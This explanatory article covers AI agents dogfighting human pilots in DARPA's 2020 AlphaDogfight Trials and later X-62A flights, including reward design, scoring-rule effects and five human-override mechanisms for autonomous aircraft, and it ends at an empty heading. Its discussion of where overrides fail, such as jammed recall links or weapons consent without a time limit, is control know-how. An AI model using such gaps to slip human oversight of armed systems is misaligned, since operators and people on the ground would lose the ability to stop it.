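# AI pilots against human pilots in air combat trials, and human override of autonomous military aircraft

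## What a dogfight, an AI pilot and a kill switch are

A dogfight is air combat at close range, in which the pilots can see each other's aircraft and manoeuvre for a shot. Since 2020 software has flown such fights against human pilots, first in simulators and then in a real jet in September 2023, as The Air Current reported. Engineers call this software an agent, and it chooses an aircraft's control inputs or manoeuvres in place of the pilot. Manufacturers have also begun to flight-test uncrewed aircraft meant to carry missiles. One of these aircraft, Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury, has flown with an inert air-to-air missile, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). All of these aircraft need a way for a person or a machine to take control from the software. The press tends to call this a "kill switch", a loose name for at least five mechanisms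 that leave the aircraft in very different states.

### The geometry of a close fight

A dogfight between two alert pilots usually starts with a merge, the moment when two aircraft flying towards each other pass. Just afterwards neither can shoot, because they point away from each other, so each pilot turns back. If one is flying north and the other south, and both turn left, one swings west and the other east. They trace two separate circles, each chasing the other's tail. If one turns left and the other right, both swing to the same side and come round nose to nose, sharing a single circle. The Aviationist's *Here Are The Basic Fighter Maneuvers Fundamentals You Need To Understand Dogfights* (2020) also calls the two-circle fight a "rate fight", because it favours the aircraft that turns through more degrees per second. The one-circle fight is a "radius fight", which favours the tighter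 turn. Navy Flight Manuals' *Air Combat Maneuvering*, a training text, tells pilots to approach each merge with a plan and to reverse their turn at the pass if they want a one-circle fight. The opponent can prevent this by reversing too.

In a dogfight, each pilot tries to get behind the other. A fighter's gun points forward, so the pilot aims by pointing the whole aircraft. According to Stillion (2015), in *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat*, hitting a manoeuvring target requires the attacker to fly in the same plane of motion as the target, be within range, and aim far enough ahead to allow for the distance the target travels while the bullets are in the air. In the jet combat of Korea and Vietnam, that distance could be 100 metres or more. This takes all of a pilot's attention, so he may not notice another aircraft preparing to attack him. Many of the great aces therefore avoided dogfights when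 they could. The German pilot Gerd Barkhorn estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of his 302 victories were against opponents who had not noticed him.

An attacker behind the target flies in roughly the same direction, so the gap between them changes slowly, and the target's gun points away from the attacker. Fighter pilots call the best such position the control zone. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a region where the defender cannot undo the attacker's advantage, roughly a cone stretching back from the defender's tail, 20 degrees wide at 2,000 feet and 40 degrees at 4,000. Pope's team had built an agent for the trials, a 2020 contest of simulated F-16 fighters run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

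In a head-on attack, each aircraft points its gun at the other, so the defender has the same chance of a hit as the attacker. In the contest's simulator, the gun did damage only between 500 and 3,000 feet, inside a narrow cone ahead of the nose. Two jets flying at each other at 400 knots each cross that range in less than two seconds and then have to avoid a collision. An attacker overtaking from behind by 50 knots stays within that range for about half a minute.

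### Within and beyond visual range

A dogfight is air combat within visual range. A pilot with no hint of where to look is unlikely to spot another fighter much beyond 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres), because the sharp part of human vision covers a cone only about 2 degrees wide. In combat beyond visual range, the pilot finds the opponent with radar or other sensors and attacks with missiles, sometimes from dozens of miles away.

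Radar-guided missiles made such attacks possible in theory by the 1960s, but pilots could not reliably tell friend from foe at that distance. Stillion counts only two confirmed kills beyond visual range in the Vietnam War. Better identification equipment, more reliable missiles and radar aircraft that could direct fighters from far behind the front later made long-range attacks more practical. Stillion's database holds 1,467 aerial victories claimed between 1965 and 2013. Pilots claimed more than 200 of those with guns in the 1970s, 26 in the 1980s, and two from 1990 on. In the 1991 Gulf War, only four of 33 engagements between coalition and Iraqi fixed-wing aircraft involved significant manoeuvring for position.

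Pilots overclaim, and Stillion thinks the true total is probably less than half of what they reported, though the shift from one weapon to another should still hold. A bigger problem is that the database has only 59 claims after 1990, and the winners of recent fights beyond visual range nearly always had better sensors and longer-ranged missiles. The record is therefore a much better guide to fights between unequal air forces than to fights between equal ones.

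Gorremans and Noël (2025), who have both been French fighter pilots, expect close combat to return. In *The Future of Air Superiority*, they argue that stealth and electronic warfare will shorten detection ranges and make missiles less likely to hit, so more fights will be decided within visual range. They think air forces that have kept up their dogfighting, guns and helmet-mounted sights would then have the advantage. Ten years earlier, Stillion thought capable opponents would try to avoid close combat because a pilot with a modern short-range missile can fire at anything in view, even an aircraft behind him, so both sides would probably die. Both forecasts could be right, since pilots may blunder into a fight that neither side would have chosen.

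Pope and colleagues explain that DARPA also began with the dogfight because it wanted to build trust in the software in the same order that human pilots learn. Pilots have to master the dogfight's basic manoeuvres before they go on to escort missions or attacks on air defences.

### From autopilot to agent

An autopilot holds a condition that someone has chosen, such as a heading or an altitude. The first ones flew in the 1910s. Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, compares this kind of rule-based automation to cruise control in a car, as quoted by Prince in *The AI Test Force*. The driver sets 30 miles per hour and the car holds it until told to stop. A combat agent gets a goal, such as winning the fight, and works out from moment to moment where to fly. Such an agent can still follow rules that programmers wrote by hand, as some did in the 2020 contest.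 Hand-written rules work well where events are predictable, but Valpiani doubts that anyone could write enough of them to drive a car through New York traffic, and an opponent in combat is at least as hard to predict as a pedestrian.

The main alternative is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent acts, the simulator returns a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the agent to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The contest's simulator gave reward only for damage to the opponent, which an untrained agent flying at random may never cause. Pope and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards and penalties during the fight, such as rewards for good position and penalties for flying too low. The choice of rewards determined how each version of the agent fought. One version was rewarded for staying behind the opponent's tail and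 learned to work its way into the control zone. Two others got no extra reward for that position and learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Pope and colleagues began with easy, scripted opponents. When their agent was winning often enough, they added its own earlier versions and imitations of rival teams' agents, about thirty opponents besides self-play, and gave it more matches against the harder ones. A single training run included tens of thousands of fights, more than any pilot flies in a career. But the agent learns to beat the opponents it trains against, in the simulator where it trains. This simulator supplied perfect state information, meaning the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude with no sensor noise, which no radar provides.

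Learned agents are also hard to inspect. Valpiani warns that an agent may act differently when given the same task twice, and Pope and colleagues found an example. The same network with the same inputs gave outputs that differed by about a millionth on two types of graphics processor. Because the agent issued fifty commands per simulated second, the differences accumulated, sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. The team worked around this by cutting off the extra decimal places. If a rounding error can decide a fight, nobody can be sure how an agent will behave from reading its code. People who put one in a real aircraft therefore want a way to override it that does not depend on understanding it.

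### Five mechanisms called a kill switch

An emergency stop on a factory robot cuts the power and the arm stays where it is, but a jet that loses its controller at 400 knots keeps moving, and what happens next depends on its height, speed and attitude at that moment. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, formally define safety as a property of a machine together with its controller, so it is undefined for a machine without one. They give the example of a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. Similarly, switching off an AI pilot only helps if something else then flies the aircraft and still has room to recover it, unless the purpose is to bring the aircraft down.

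| Mechanism | Who or what triggers it | What it needs | State of the aircraft afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengage switch | A pilot on board | An alert pilot and working controls | Flying, with the pilot in control |
| Run-time assurance | An automatic monitor, near a safety limit | Good sensor data, a correct model of the aircraft, a backup controller | Flying on corrected or backup commands, until the agent or a pilot resumes |
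| Recall or lost-link behaviour | An operator's command (recall), or loss of contact (lost link) | A radio link for recall; a stored plan and working navigation for lost link | Flying under onboard software, usually to a set point to circle or land |
| Flight termination | An operator's command or an automatic device | A radio link for the command, or onboard logic; a safe place to come down | Falling or under a parachute, and probably wrecked |
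| Withholding weapons consent | A person who does not authorise a shot | A lock that blocks firing without consent | Flying, with the agent still in control |

The disengage switch comes closest to what most people imagine a kill switch to be. The Aviationist notes that test pilots on board the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for these experiments, can disconnect the AI agent and fly the jet themselves. An F-16 pilot's commands go through a flight-control computer, which keeps running when the agent is disconnected, so the switch changes only who gives the commands. It works only if the pilot notices the trouble and is able to act.

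Run-time assurance covers some of the cases in which the pilot cannot intervene. A monitor compares the aircraft's state with its safety limits, and a backup controller replaces or corrects the commands when the aircraft gets too close to a limit. It works the same way whether the commands come from software or from a human. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, leaving nobody able to use a disengage switch. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

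The weakness of run-time assurance is that its guarantees no longer hold when the real aircraft differs too much from the model the system uses. The Air Current reports that the X-62A's automatic monitor checks more than 200 limits and, when the jet approaches one, disconnects the agent, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot, who is on board to take over. The limits can also be rules people choose for a particular flight. Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades* mentions tests of software meant to keep autonomous aircraft inside boundaries set by the user.

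An aircraft with nobody on board is controlled by radio or by instructions stored before take-off. Recall is an order to come back, and it works only while the radio link does. In a war, the enemy may jam that link. Lost-link behaviour is the stored plan the aircraft follows when contact fails. It might climb, fly to a set point and circle there, or go home and land. This lets the aircraft survive a loss of contact, but nobody can correct the plan until contact returns. If the aircraft is heading for people and nothing else has worked, flight termination deliberately ends the flight, for example by cutting the engine or moving the control surfaces to a position from which the aircraft cannot recover. This protects people on the ground only if the aircraft comes down in a less populated place than the one it was heading for.

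Weapons consent is a person's authorisation for a particular shot or a bounded set of shots. Withholding it does not restrict how the aircraft flies, so an agent without consent can still collide with another aircraft or stray across a border. It has an advantage over recall when the radio fails, because an aircraft that cannot receive consent cannot fire if the lock blocks every shot without it. But if consent given before the link failed covered several shots and had no time limit, the aircraft may still be free to take the remaining ones.

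### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before it acts, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. If that person is busy, slow or out of contact, only the second kind will act.

Both phrases apply to a particular decision rather than to a whole aircraft. No one can approve fifty control inputs a second, so a person can at best be on the loop for the flying. A person can approve only something larger and slower, such as a manoeuvre, a target or a shot. An aircraft can therefore have a human on the loop for its manoeuvres and in the loop for its missiles. Being in the loop does not guarantee much by itself, because a person with two seconds and a single blip on a screen can approve a shot without being able to judge it. The international argument over "meaningful human control" is about how much more than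 a button press people should have.

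## The 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials

Software had beaten an experienced fighter pilot in a simulator four years before DARPA's contest. In 2016 Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, flew repeatedly against a program called ALPHA and never shot it down, the magazine Discover reported. ALPHA was a genetic fuzzy tree. Its fuzzy rules use loose categories such as "close" or "fast", which can apply partially. The tree splits one large decision into many small ones, so that no single rule has to cover hundreds of factors. The genetic part is the training, in which a computer keeps and recombines the sets of rules that perform best. The finished program needed no more computing power than a $35 Raspberry Pi, according to DSIAC's *Genetic Fuzzy Tree AI Beats Tactical Experts in Combat Simulations* (2016), a notice from a Pentagon information centre. But Lee was taking part in the research, and AVweb's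 *Artificial Intelligence Outflies A Fighter Pilot* mentions that the developers still planned more realistic models of aerodynamics and sensors.

### The contest

DARPA planned the AlphaDogfight Trials as a first step towards Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that later put AI agents into a real jet. It chose eight teams and hired the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) to build the simulator and run the events. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the laboratory's account. DARPA wanted to know whether software could learn to dogfight at all, and whether companies other than the usual defence contractors would take part. The teams ranged from Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, to a firm of four people, and they competed without prize money.

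Each fight was between two simulated F-16s armed only with guns. The flight model came from JSBSim, open-source software that computes how an aircraft moves and rotates in response to its controls. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or it dropped below 1,000 feet, a "hard deck" that stood in for the ground. If both were still flying after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

The agents struggled just to fly at the first trial, in November 2019, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. They fought opponents that APL had written. The easiest, "Zombie", flew straight and level like a cruise missile, and the hardest had learned by self-play. By the second trial, in January 2020, Air Force pilots thought some of the agents' flying looked much like the basic manoeuvres they had learned themselves.

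DARPA had planned to hold the final in Las Vegas in April, but the pandemic delayed it until August and moved it online. The delay may have affected the result. Brett Darcey, vice president of Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that his team had been far ahead in the spring. He said its rivals then caught up while Heron was stuck, and he was not sure Heron would have won in June or July.

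The final ran from 18 to 20 August 2020. On the first day the teams fought APL's agents. On the second, each pair of teams fought twenty times, from starting positions that ranged from good to bad. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) describes Perspecta Labs' agent running away, unsuccessfully, on both days. The top four teams advanced to a knockout on the third day, with twenty fights per round from starting positions that gave neither side an advantage. Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13-2, and Heron beat Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, 17-2. The fights missing from those scores were presumably draws. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin 16-4.

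### Five fights against Banger

Heron's agent, Falco, competed against a human pilot that same day. The pilot used only his call sign, Banger, for security reasons. He had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force Weapons School's instructor course, which trains the service's best pilots to teach tactics. He flew from a chair with replica controls, wearing a virtual-reality headset.

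Falco and Banger fought five times, from neutral starts at different altitudes, and Falco won all five. Most of the fights ended almost as soon as the aircraft met. Banger flew much as F-16 pilots learn to, and Falco hit him with accurate shots from ahead at the merge. He survived the early passes only in the fifth fight, when he pulled hard out of the plane in which the two aircraft were turning and took the fight down towards the hard deck. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, thought Banger was trying to exploit a weakness in Heron's earlier agents, which had flown into the deck in almost half of their defensive situations. Heron had spent the months before the final fixing this, and Falco stayed above the deck and won. The match took about ten minutes.

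The other top teams could also fly a best-of-five match against a weapons-school graduate, and Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's agent, like Falco, won 5-0. It took shots from head-on and from the side and exploited the pilot's mistakes. Pope and colleagues do not name the pilot, who may have been Banger again.

### How Lockheed Martin's agent flew

Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, is the best documented of the eight. Fifty times per simulated second, it received a list of numbers describing both aircraft, including their altitude, attitude, velocity and rates of turn. It then output four numbers, one each for the ailerons (which roll the aircraft), the elevator (which pitches the nose up or down), the rudder and the throttle.

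Three separately trained neural networks, or policies, could each turn the first list into the second and fly a whole fight alone. A fourth network, the policy selector, chose ten times a second which of the three had the controls, based on the geometry of the fight. The chosen policy issued five sets of commands before the next selection.

Pope and colleagues trained all four networks with a method called soft actor-critic, in which two networks learn together. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given action in a given situation. The actor chooses the actions, and training shifts it towards those that the critic rates highly. "Soft" refers to a bonus for variety. At each step the actor is trying to maximise

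r + αH

summed over the steps to come, where r is the reward, H is the entropy of its choices (how evenly it spreads them over the possible actions) and α sets how much variety counts. Without the bonus, an agent that stumbles on a passable manoeuvre may keep repeating it and never find a better one.

The three policies differed mainly in their rewards, which used two angles. The track angle, θ, is how far the agent's nose points away from the opponent. The adverse angle, φ, is how far the agent sits from the line behind the opponent's tail. Both run from 0 to 180 degrees, and Pope and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. The "control zone" policy, which tried to settle behind the opponent, earned a position reward of

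(θ − 2) · S(φ) − θ + 1

where S is a smooth switch that goes from 0 to 1 as the agent passes from the opponent's rear half to its front half. Behind the opponent, S is about 0 and the reward is 1 − θ, so aiming straight at the opponent earns 1 and pointing directly away earns nothing. In front of the opponent's nose, S is about 1, θ cancels out and the reward is −1 wherever the agent points. A well-aimed head-on attack therefore scored as badly for position as being chased, although hits earned a separate reward.

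The other two policies, the "aggressive shooter" and the "conservative shooter", instead received a penalty of θ^(4/9) for not pointing at the opponent. The exponent keeps the penalty significant even when the aim is only a few degrees off. An error of 10 degrees gives a penalty of 0.28 and an error of 1 degree gives 0.10, whereas a proportional penalty would be about 0.006 at 1 degree. The aggressive shooter's reward for a hit doubled as the range fell from 2,900 to 1,000 feet, so it flew in close. The conservative shooter received the same reward for a hit at almost any range and tended to hold a scoring position even when it did little damage.

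The team trained each of these policies for up to a month, froze them, and then trained the selector for up to a week. The selector's reward depended mostly on hits given and taken. The aggressive shooter did better from head-on starts and the control zone policy from neutral ones. The selector did at least as well as the best of the three policies against every opponent. The team built thirteen versions of the whole agent and entered one that had won 191 and lost 57 of 300 test fights against three sparring partners.

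### What Heron has disclosed about Falco

Heron described its agent mostly in interviews, so less detail is available. It trained Falco with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method that limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour. Heron had begun with soft actor-critic but switched in about February or March 2020, when its agents stopped improving. Darcey concluded that the old method had been holding them back. Lockheed Martin reached the final using soft actor-critic, so the method cannot be much of a handicap in general.

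Heron trained Falco for about five weeks in a league of 102 agents that had different rewards, networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. Darcey compared the league to the one behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Sources differ on how much experience this gave Falco. Aviation Week wrote of billions of dogfights, but Heron counted four billion time steps, which Darcey thought lasted a tenth of a second each. That comes to a little under 13 years of flying, or 1.3 million full-length fights. Darcey's own total was 31 years, which would require many more steps or longer ones.

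Heron used simple rewards that depended mostly on the angle and distance to the target, and nobody told the agent to shoot at the merge. According to Darcey, the agents in the league became so good at ordinary manoeuvring that they could no longer get behind each other, and their fights ended in draws. Some agents then began to win by shooting head-on at the first pass and, if that failed, setting up another. Heron entered Falco, an agent that won often and fought head-on. Falco could still get behind Lockheed Martin's agent or Banger when they refused the head-on pass and the fight became a two-circle chase.

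The contest's scoring rule explains Heron's win better than the difference in methods that Darcey described to Janes. Darcey said Heron won because it used reinforcement learning for everything, from the controls to the tactics, while other contractors relied on expert systems, meaning rules written by people. But Heron's closest rivals also used learned networks. Lockheed Martin's all learned by trial and error, although people chose the three roles. Aurora's engineers started from hand-written rules, but *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)* (Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues, 2021) shows that they moved on to a hierarchy of learned networks much like Lockheed Martin's.

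### The scoring rule and the head-on shot

The simulated gun fired no bullets. An opponent inside the gun's cone, which was 2 degrees wide, lost health at a rate that depended only on distance. At d feet, between 500 and 3,000, the damage per second was

(3000 − d) / 2500

Pope and colleagues do not give an aircraft's starting health. The table assumes that it was 1.

| Distance | Damage per second | Time to a kill | Width of the cone |
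|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | 1.0 | 1 second | 17 ft |
| 1,000 ft | 0.8 | 1.25 seconds | 35 ft |
| 2,000 ft | 0.4 | 2.5 seconds | 70 ft |
| 2,900 ft | 0.04 | 25 seconds | 101 ft |

The assumed health of 1 may be wrong. Pope and colleagues mention fights that ended a single step after the first hit, which is hard to explain with a health of 1 unless the loser also flew into the hard deck. If aircraft had much less health than that, kills came even faster.

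The formula has no term for the direction of the attack, so a second of good aim from in front does as much damage as a second from behind. Getting behind a skilled opponent can take minutes or never happen, but a head-on pass is available immediately in every fight with a neutral start. The damage rate averages 0.5 per second over the whole range, and an aircraft closing at v feet per second spends 2500/v seconds in it, so a perfectly aimed pass does 1250/v of damage. Two jets flying at each other at 400 knots each close at about 1,350 feet per second, which gives 0.93. At 370 knots each or slower, one perfectly aimed pass is enough for a kill.

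Both aircraft can shoot during that pass, so the outcome depends on which one holds its aim better. Suppose two jets meet at 370 knots each, and one keeps the other in its cone throughout while the other does so only 90 per cent of the time. The first kills the second and survives with a tenth of its health. Lockheed Martin's agent lost to Heron's agent, Falco, in much this way. Pope and colleagues write that Lockheed Martin's agent usually failed to survive the first nose-to-nose exchange, and that Falco often had only a little health left at the end.

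The two teams give different explanations for the gap in aim and damage, and both could be right. Bell credits smooth control. Falco issued about ten commands a second where most rivals issued fifty, which forced it to commit to a path for the next few seconds and kept its nose steady. Lockheed Martin's agent drifted out of line for fractions of a second, and Falco gained the advantage in those moments. Pope and colleagues point to range. Their agent scored 7 per cent more hits, but from further away, where hits do less damage. Inside 800 feet it tended to break off the attack and position itself for the next pass, while Falco kept attacking. They suspect this was a side effect of training. They had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten to give the agents more shooting to learn from, and a pilot with ten times the health can wait for a better shot. They had also hidden the opponent's health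 from the agent, so it would turn away from an enemy without knowing that it was nearly destroyed.

Human pilots have good reasons not to fight like this. In training, US Air Force pilots must not pass within 500 feet of each other or take gunshots at angles above 135 degrees, according to Aviation Week. Pilots normally measure that angle from the target's tail, so 180 degrees is head-on and the limit rules out the whole front quarter. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020) also requires pilots to break off a practice fight when they reach such a limit or come inside the minimum range, even if nobody is in danger. The trials did not impose these limits, and Colonel Daniel Javorsek, DARPA's manager for the programme, said that both aircraft in the final match routinely broke them. Banger was therefore free to fly head-on, and sometimes came close enough to break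 the training rules, but he had spent his career learning not to. He said that he might not be comfortable steering towards a possible collision or taking the head-on shot, and that the AI would exploit this.

These rules protect pilots in training and would not apply in a war. A commander might well accept the risk of a collision for an aircraft with nobody in it, and Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take the head-on shot for him. Pope and colleagues, whose agent finished second, argue that its more careful approach would suit missions where the aircraft has to survive. They had an interest in saying so, but their argument holds for any aircraft that carries a person or costs too much to lose in exchange for one enemy aircraft.

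### What five wins in five can show

Critics said afterwards that Falco had an unfair advantage and that DARPA had oversold the result. Darcey largely agreed. He said Heron had known from the start that its agent would have perfect state information, but that the aim was to show that people should take the technology seriously.

This advantage was large because the gun cone was so narrow. At 1,000 feet the cone is about as wide as an F-16's wingspan, so misjudging the opponent's direction by one degree turns a hit into a miss. Falco never had to estimate that direction, and it never lost sight of Banger behind its own tail or in the glare of the sun. DeMay and colleagues, who otherwise call the trials a success, list perfect state information among the "unrealistic characteristics" of the wins over human pilots.

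APL tried to give the pilot the same information as the agent. His headset showed the range, the closing speed and an enlarged outline of the opponent. An icon pointed towards the opponent when it was out of view, and the picture flashed red when he was being hit. But he had to notice these cues, read them and react, while the agent received everything as numbers fifty times a second. Fighter pilots also do not usually train in virtual reality, as noted by GTRI (2020), the Georgia Tech institute that finished sixth.

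Some conditions helped Banger. He did not have to strain against the force of hard turns, which in a real F-16 would have tired him and narrowed his vision. He could change his tactics between fights, while the rules barred the agents from learning during the event. DIGIT reports that Falco had to stay within the g-forces a human could stand, so it did not win by turning harder than a crewed jet can. On the other hand, nobody's life was at stake, so there was no danger in trying a tactic that risked a collision.

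The sample was also small, at five fights. If Falco had a fixed chance p of beating Banger in each fight, and the fights were independent, its chance of winning all five was p⁵. An agent only as good as its opponent would do this once in 32 tries, so the result is reasonable evidence that Falco was stronger in this simulator, but weak evidence that it was much stronger. The usual lower limit on p is the value at which five straight wins would happen only 5 per cent of the time. This is the fifth root of 0.05, so Falco's true win rate could have been as low as about 55 per cent.

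The fights were also not really independent. Falco did not change between them and won most of them in the same way, so they are closer to one weakness found several times than to five separate tests. The fifth fight, in which Banger tried something else, was the longest, and nobody knows how more fights would have gone. Adding Lockheed Martin's five wins raises the lower limit to 74 per cent, but that figure combines results from two different agents and possibly the same pilot twice. More fights with the same one or two pilots would still not show how F-16 pilots in general would do.

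The speed of the kills matters as well as the score, because a pilot who is repeatedly shot down at the merge is not losing through bad luck alone. The results probably mean that Falco was far better than the human pilot at aiming a narrow cone when it knew exactly where the target was, and that the contest made this skill decisive.

### Trust and teaming

The organisers answered the critics mainly by pointing to their goals. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek says the goal was to earn the respect of a fighter pilot, and eventually of fighter pilots in general. He also limits his claim that the AI had consistently beaten a pilot to "this limited environment". DARPA planned for an agent to handle the dogfight while the pilot on board supervised several aircraft and thought about the wider battle. DeMay and colleagues also write that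 the aim is not to replace pilots.

By that standard, the trials had some early success. Banger said that claiming not to trust the AI's fine control of the aircraft would show a lack of integrity. Javorsek said he would consider the trials a success if they had convinced even a couple of pilots that the agent was making intelligent decisions. But the trials tested only aiming, and trusting an agent to aim is far less than trusting it as a partner. DARPA left measuring pilots' trust to the next stage, in real aircraft.

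Falco was badly suited to teamwork. Darcey said it could not accept input from a human or anyone else. It had also learned to fight alone, and would respond badly to a human wingman, who would not make the same head-on passes. Heron planned next to test whether Falco could control a real aircraft at all. The company would use cheap drones with a wingspan of two or three feet because, Darcey explained, Heron expected to crash them. Falco would still receive the opponent's exact position, as in the simulator.

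## The X-62A flights

Heron had meant to try its agent in small drones next, and DARPA had planned a similar stage with scaled-down aircraft but skipped it and went straight to a full-size fighter. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who by then managed Air Combat Evolution (ACE), estimated in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that this saved at least a year. Shield AI, which makes autonomous flight software, had bought Heron in 2021.

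The simulator made the 2020 contest easier for the agents. The simulated F-16 always responded as it had in training, the agent received the opponent's exact position, and a collision had no real consequences. The flights since 2022 have gradually removed these advantages, and the agents kept access to the opponent's exact position the longest.

### A flying simulator

The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that has flown since the 1990s and was originally used to imitate other aircraft. An onboard computer uses a model of another aircraft to calculate how that aircraft would respond to the pilot's stick, then moves the X-62A's control surfaces to produce the same motion. This lets a test pilot experience how the other aircraft handles while flying the F-16.

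An upgrade completed in 2022 let software give the X-62A's commands instead of the pilot. Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight-controls engineer for the jet, explains in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* that an AI agent sends its commands as if it were flying a simulated X-62A. It can therefore move from the laboratory to the aircraft with little change to how it is connected. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers can replace one agent with another in minutes, and the jet can imitate an MQ-20 drone.

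Valpiani said that neither civil nor military authorities had a procedure for approving machine-learning agents in systems that an aircraft needs to stay in the air. The X-62A could still fly with these agents because a safety pilot and an automatic monitor could each disconnect them.

### Real aircraft, simulated opponents

AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, on twelve flights shared by two programmes. The Air Force Research Laboratory's agents fought one-on-one beyond visual range against a simulated adversary. DARPA's agents flew dogfights against other agents that existed only in software. DARPA's agents came from Shield AI, EpiSci, PhysicsAI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which had run the 2020 contest. In Popular Science's *Why DARPA put AI at the controls of a fighter jet*, Hefron said that each of DARPA's flights lasted about an hour and a half. The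 pilot in the front seat ran the tests while the safety pilot in the back watched over the aircraft.

The agents now had to control a real jet, which never behaves exactly like its model. Software generated their opponents, so the agents still received the opponents' exact positions and there was no real aircraft to hit. Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results, without specifying them.

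Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* reports that during early test flights, pilots noticed the company's agent closing in too aggressively for a gunshot. An attacker overtaking by 200 knots crosses the 2020 contest's gun range in about seven seconds, and may then overshoot and end up in front of its target. The contest's scoring had encouraged this kind of aggressive approach. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance. Engineers added it to the agent's training, and Shield AI reports that the next flights were more precise and safer.

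Andrew Metrick, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Popular Science that putting the agents into a real aircraft was "a pretty big step". But he wondered whether an agent could recover if the jet stalled or otherwise failed to respond as expected. A dozen flights without a major problem cannot show whether it could, because they included few or no such emergencies, and the safety pilot would be expected to take over in a serious one.

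DARPA also began to measure pilots' trust in the agents, which it had put off doing in 2020. Test pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physical responses. These responses gave clues to whether a pilot was leaving the dogfight to the agent. Trust matters because a pilot who keeps checking on the agent gains little from it, even if it flies well.

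### Dogfights against a crewed F-16

In September 2023, the X-62A fought an F-16 with a human pilot for about two weeks above Edwards Air Force Base in California. By then, the programme had made 21 test flights in three periods since the previous December. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily.

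The team first flew fights in which the agent defended, then fights in which it attacked, and finally nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other. This order put the most dangerous set-up last. When the agent defends, the human pilot behind it can control the distance between the jets, but a nose-to-nose pass leaves the least time to correct a mistake.

The human pilot in the F-16 could do things that no scripted opponent had done, and a collision could now kill people. Shield AI lists limits at which a fight had to stop, including an altitude of 10,000 feet and a separation of 1,000 feet. A speaker in DARPA's video about the flights said that the agents never broke the training rules.

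Those rules matter when comparing these fights with the five that Heron's agent, Falco, won in 2020. Falco won mostly with head-on gunshots, which Air Force training rules forbid. Even if the rules had allowed these shots, keeping the jets apart would have made them less effective. Under the 2020 damage formula, a perfectly aimed head-on pass that stops at 2,000 feet does 16 per cent of the damage of one that continues to 500 feet. To do well in 2023, an agent therefore had to manoeuvre, which the 2020 final had barely tested.

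The agent probably had excellent information about its opponent's position. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, notes that the X-62A did not yet use real-world sensors or face non-cooperative adversaries. The F-16's pilot was trying to win the fight but not to hide his position, which must have reached the agent without such sensors, most likely by radio from the F-16's own navigation system. Position data sent this way is less perfect than a simulator's, but it does not fail when the opponent is behind the agent's aircraft or in the sun.

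### Whose speed was 1,200 miles per hour?

Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen, then the Test Pilot School's deputy commandant, said that in the nose-to-nose fights "we got as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour". She did not say whether that was each jet's own speed or their closing speed. The Washington Times (2024) took it as the X-62A's own speed. Smithsonian Magazine's *Up to Speed* (2024) described jets "flying at one another at 1,200 mph", which suggests the closing speed but could mean either.

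It was almost certainly the closing speed, with each jet flying at about 600 miles per hour. An F-16 can exceed 1,200 miles per hour at high altitude, but it cannot dogfight at that speed. The radius of a level turn is

v² / (g√(n² − 1))

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the load on the aircraft in multiples of gravity. At 1,200 miles per hour and seven times the force of gravity, which is a very hard turn, the radius is about 2.6 miles. A half-turn would carry the jet more than five miles to one side, well beyond the distance at which pilots can usually spot another fighter. At 600 miles per hour the radius is a quarter as large and the fight stays within sight. The lower speed also fits the Air Force secretary's flight in the same aircraft eight months later, which reached a little over 550 miles per hour.

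At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour (1,760 feet per second), two jets 2,000 feet apart and flying straight at each other would collide in 1.1 seconds, which leaves a safety pilot very little time to react.

### What the Air Force withheld and what it claimed

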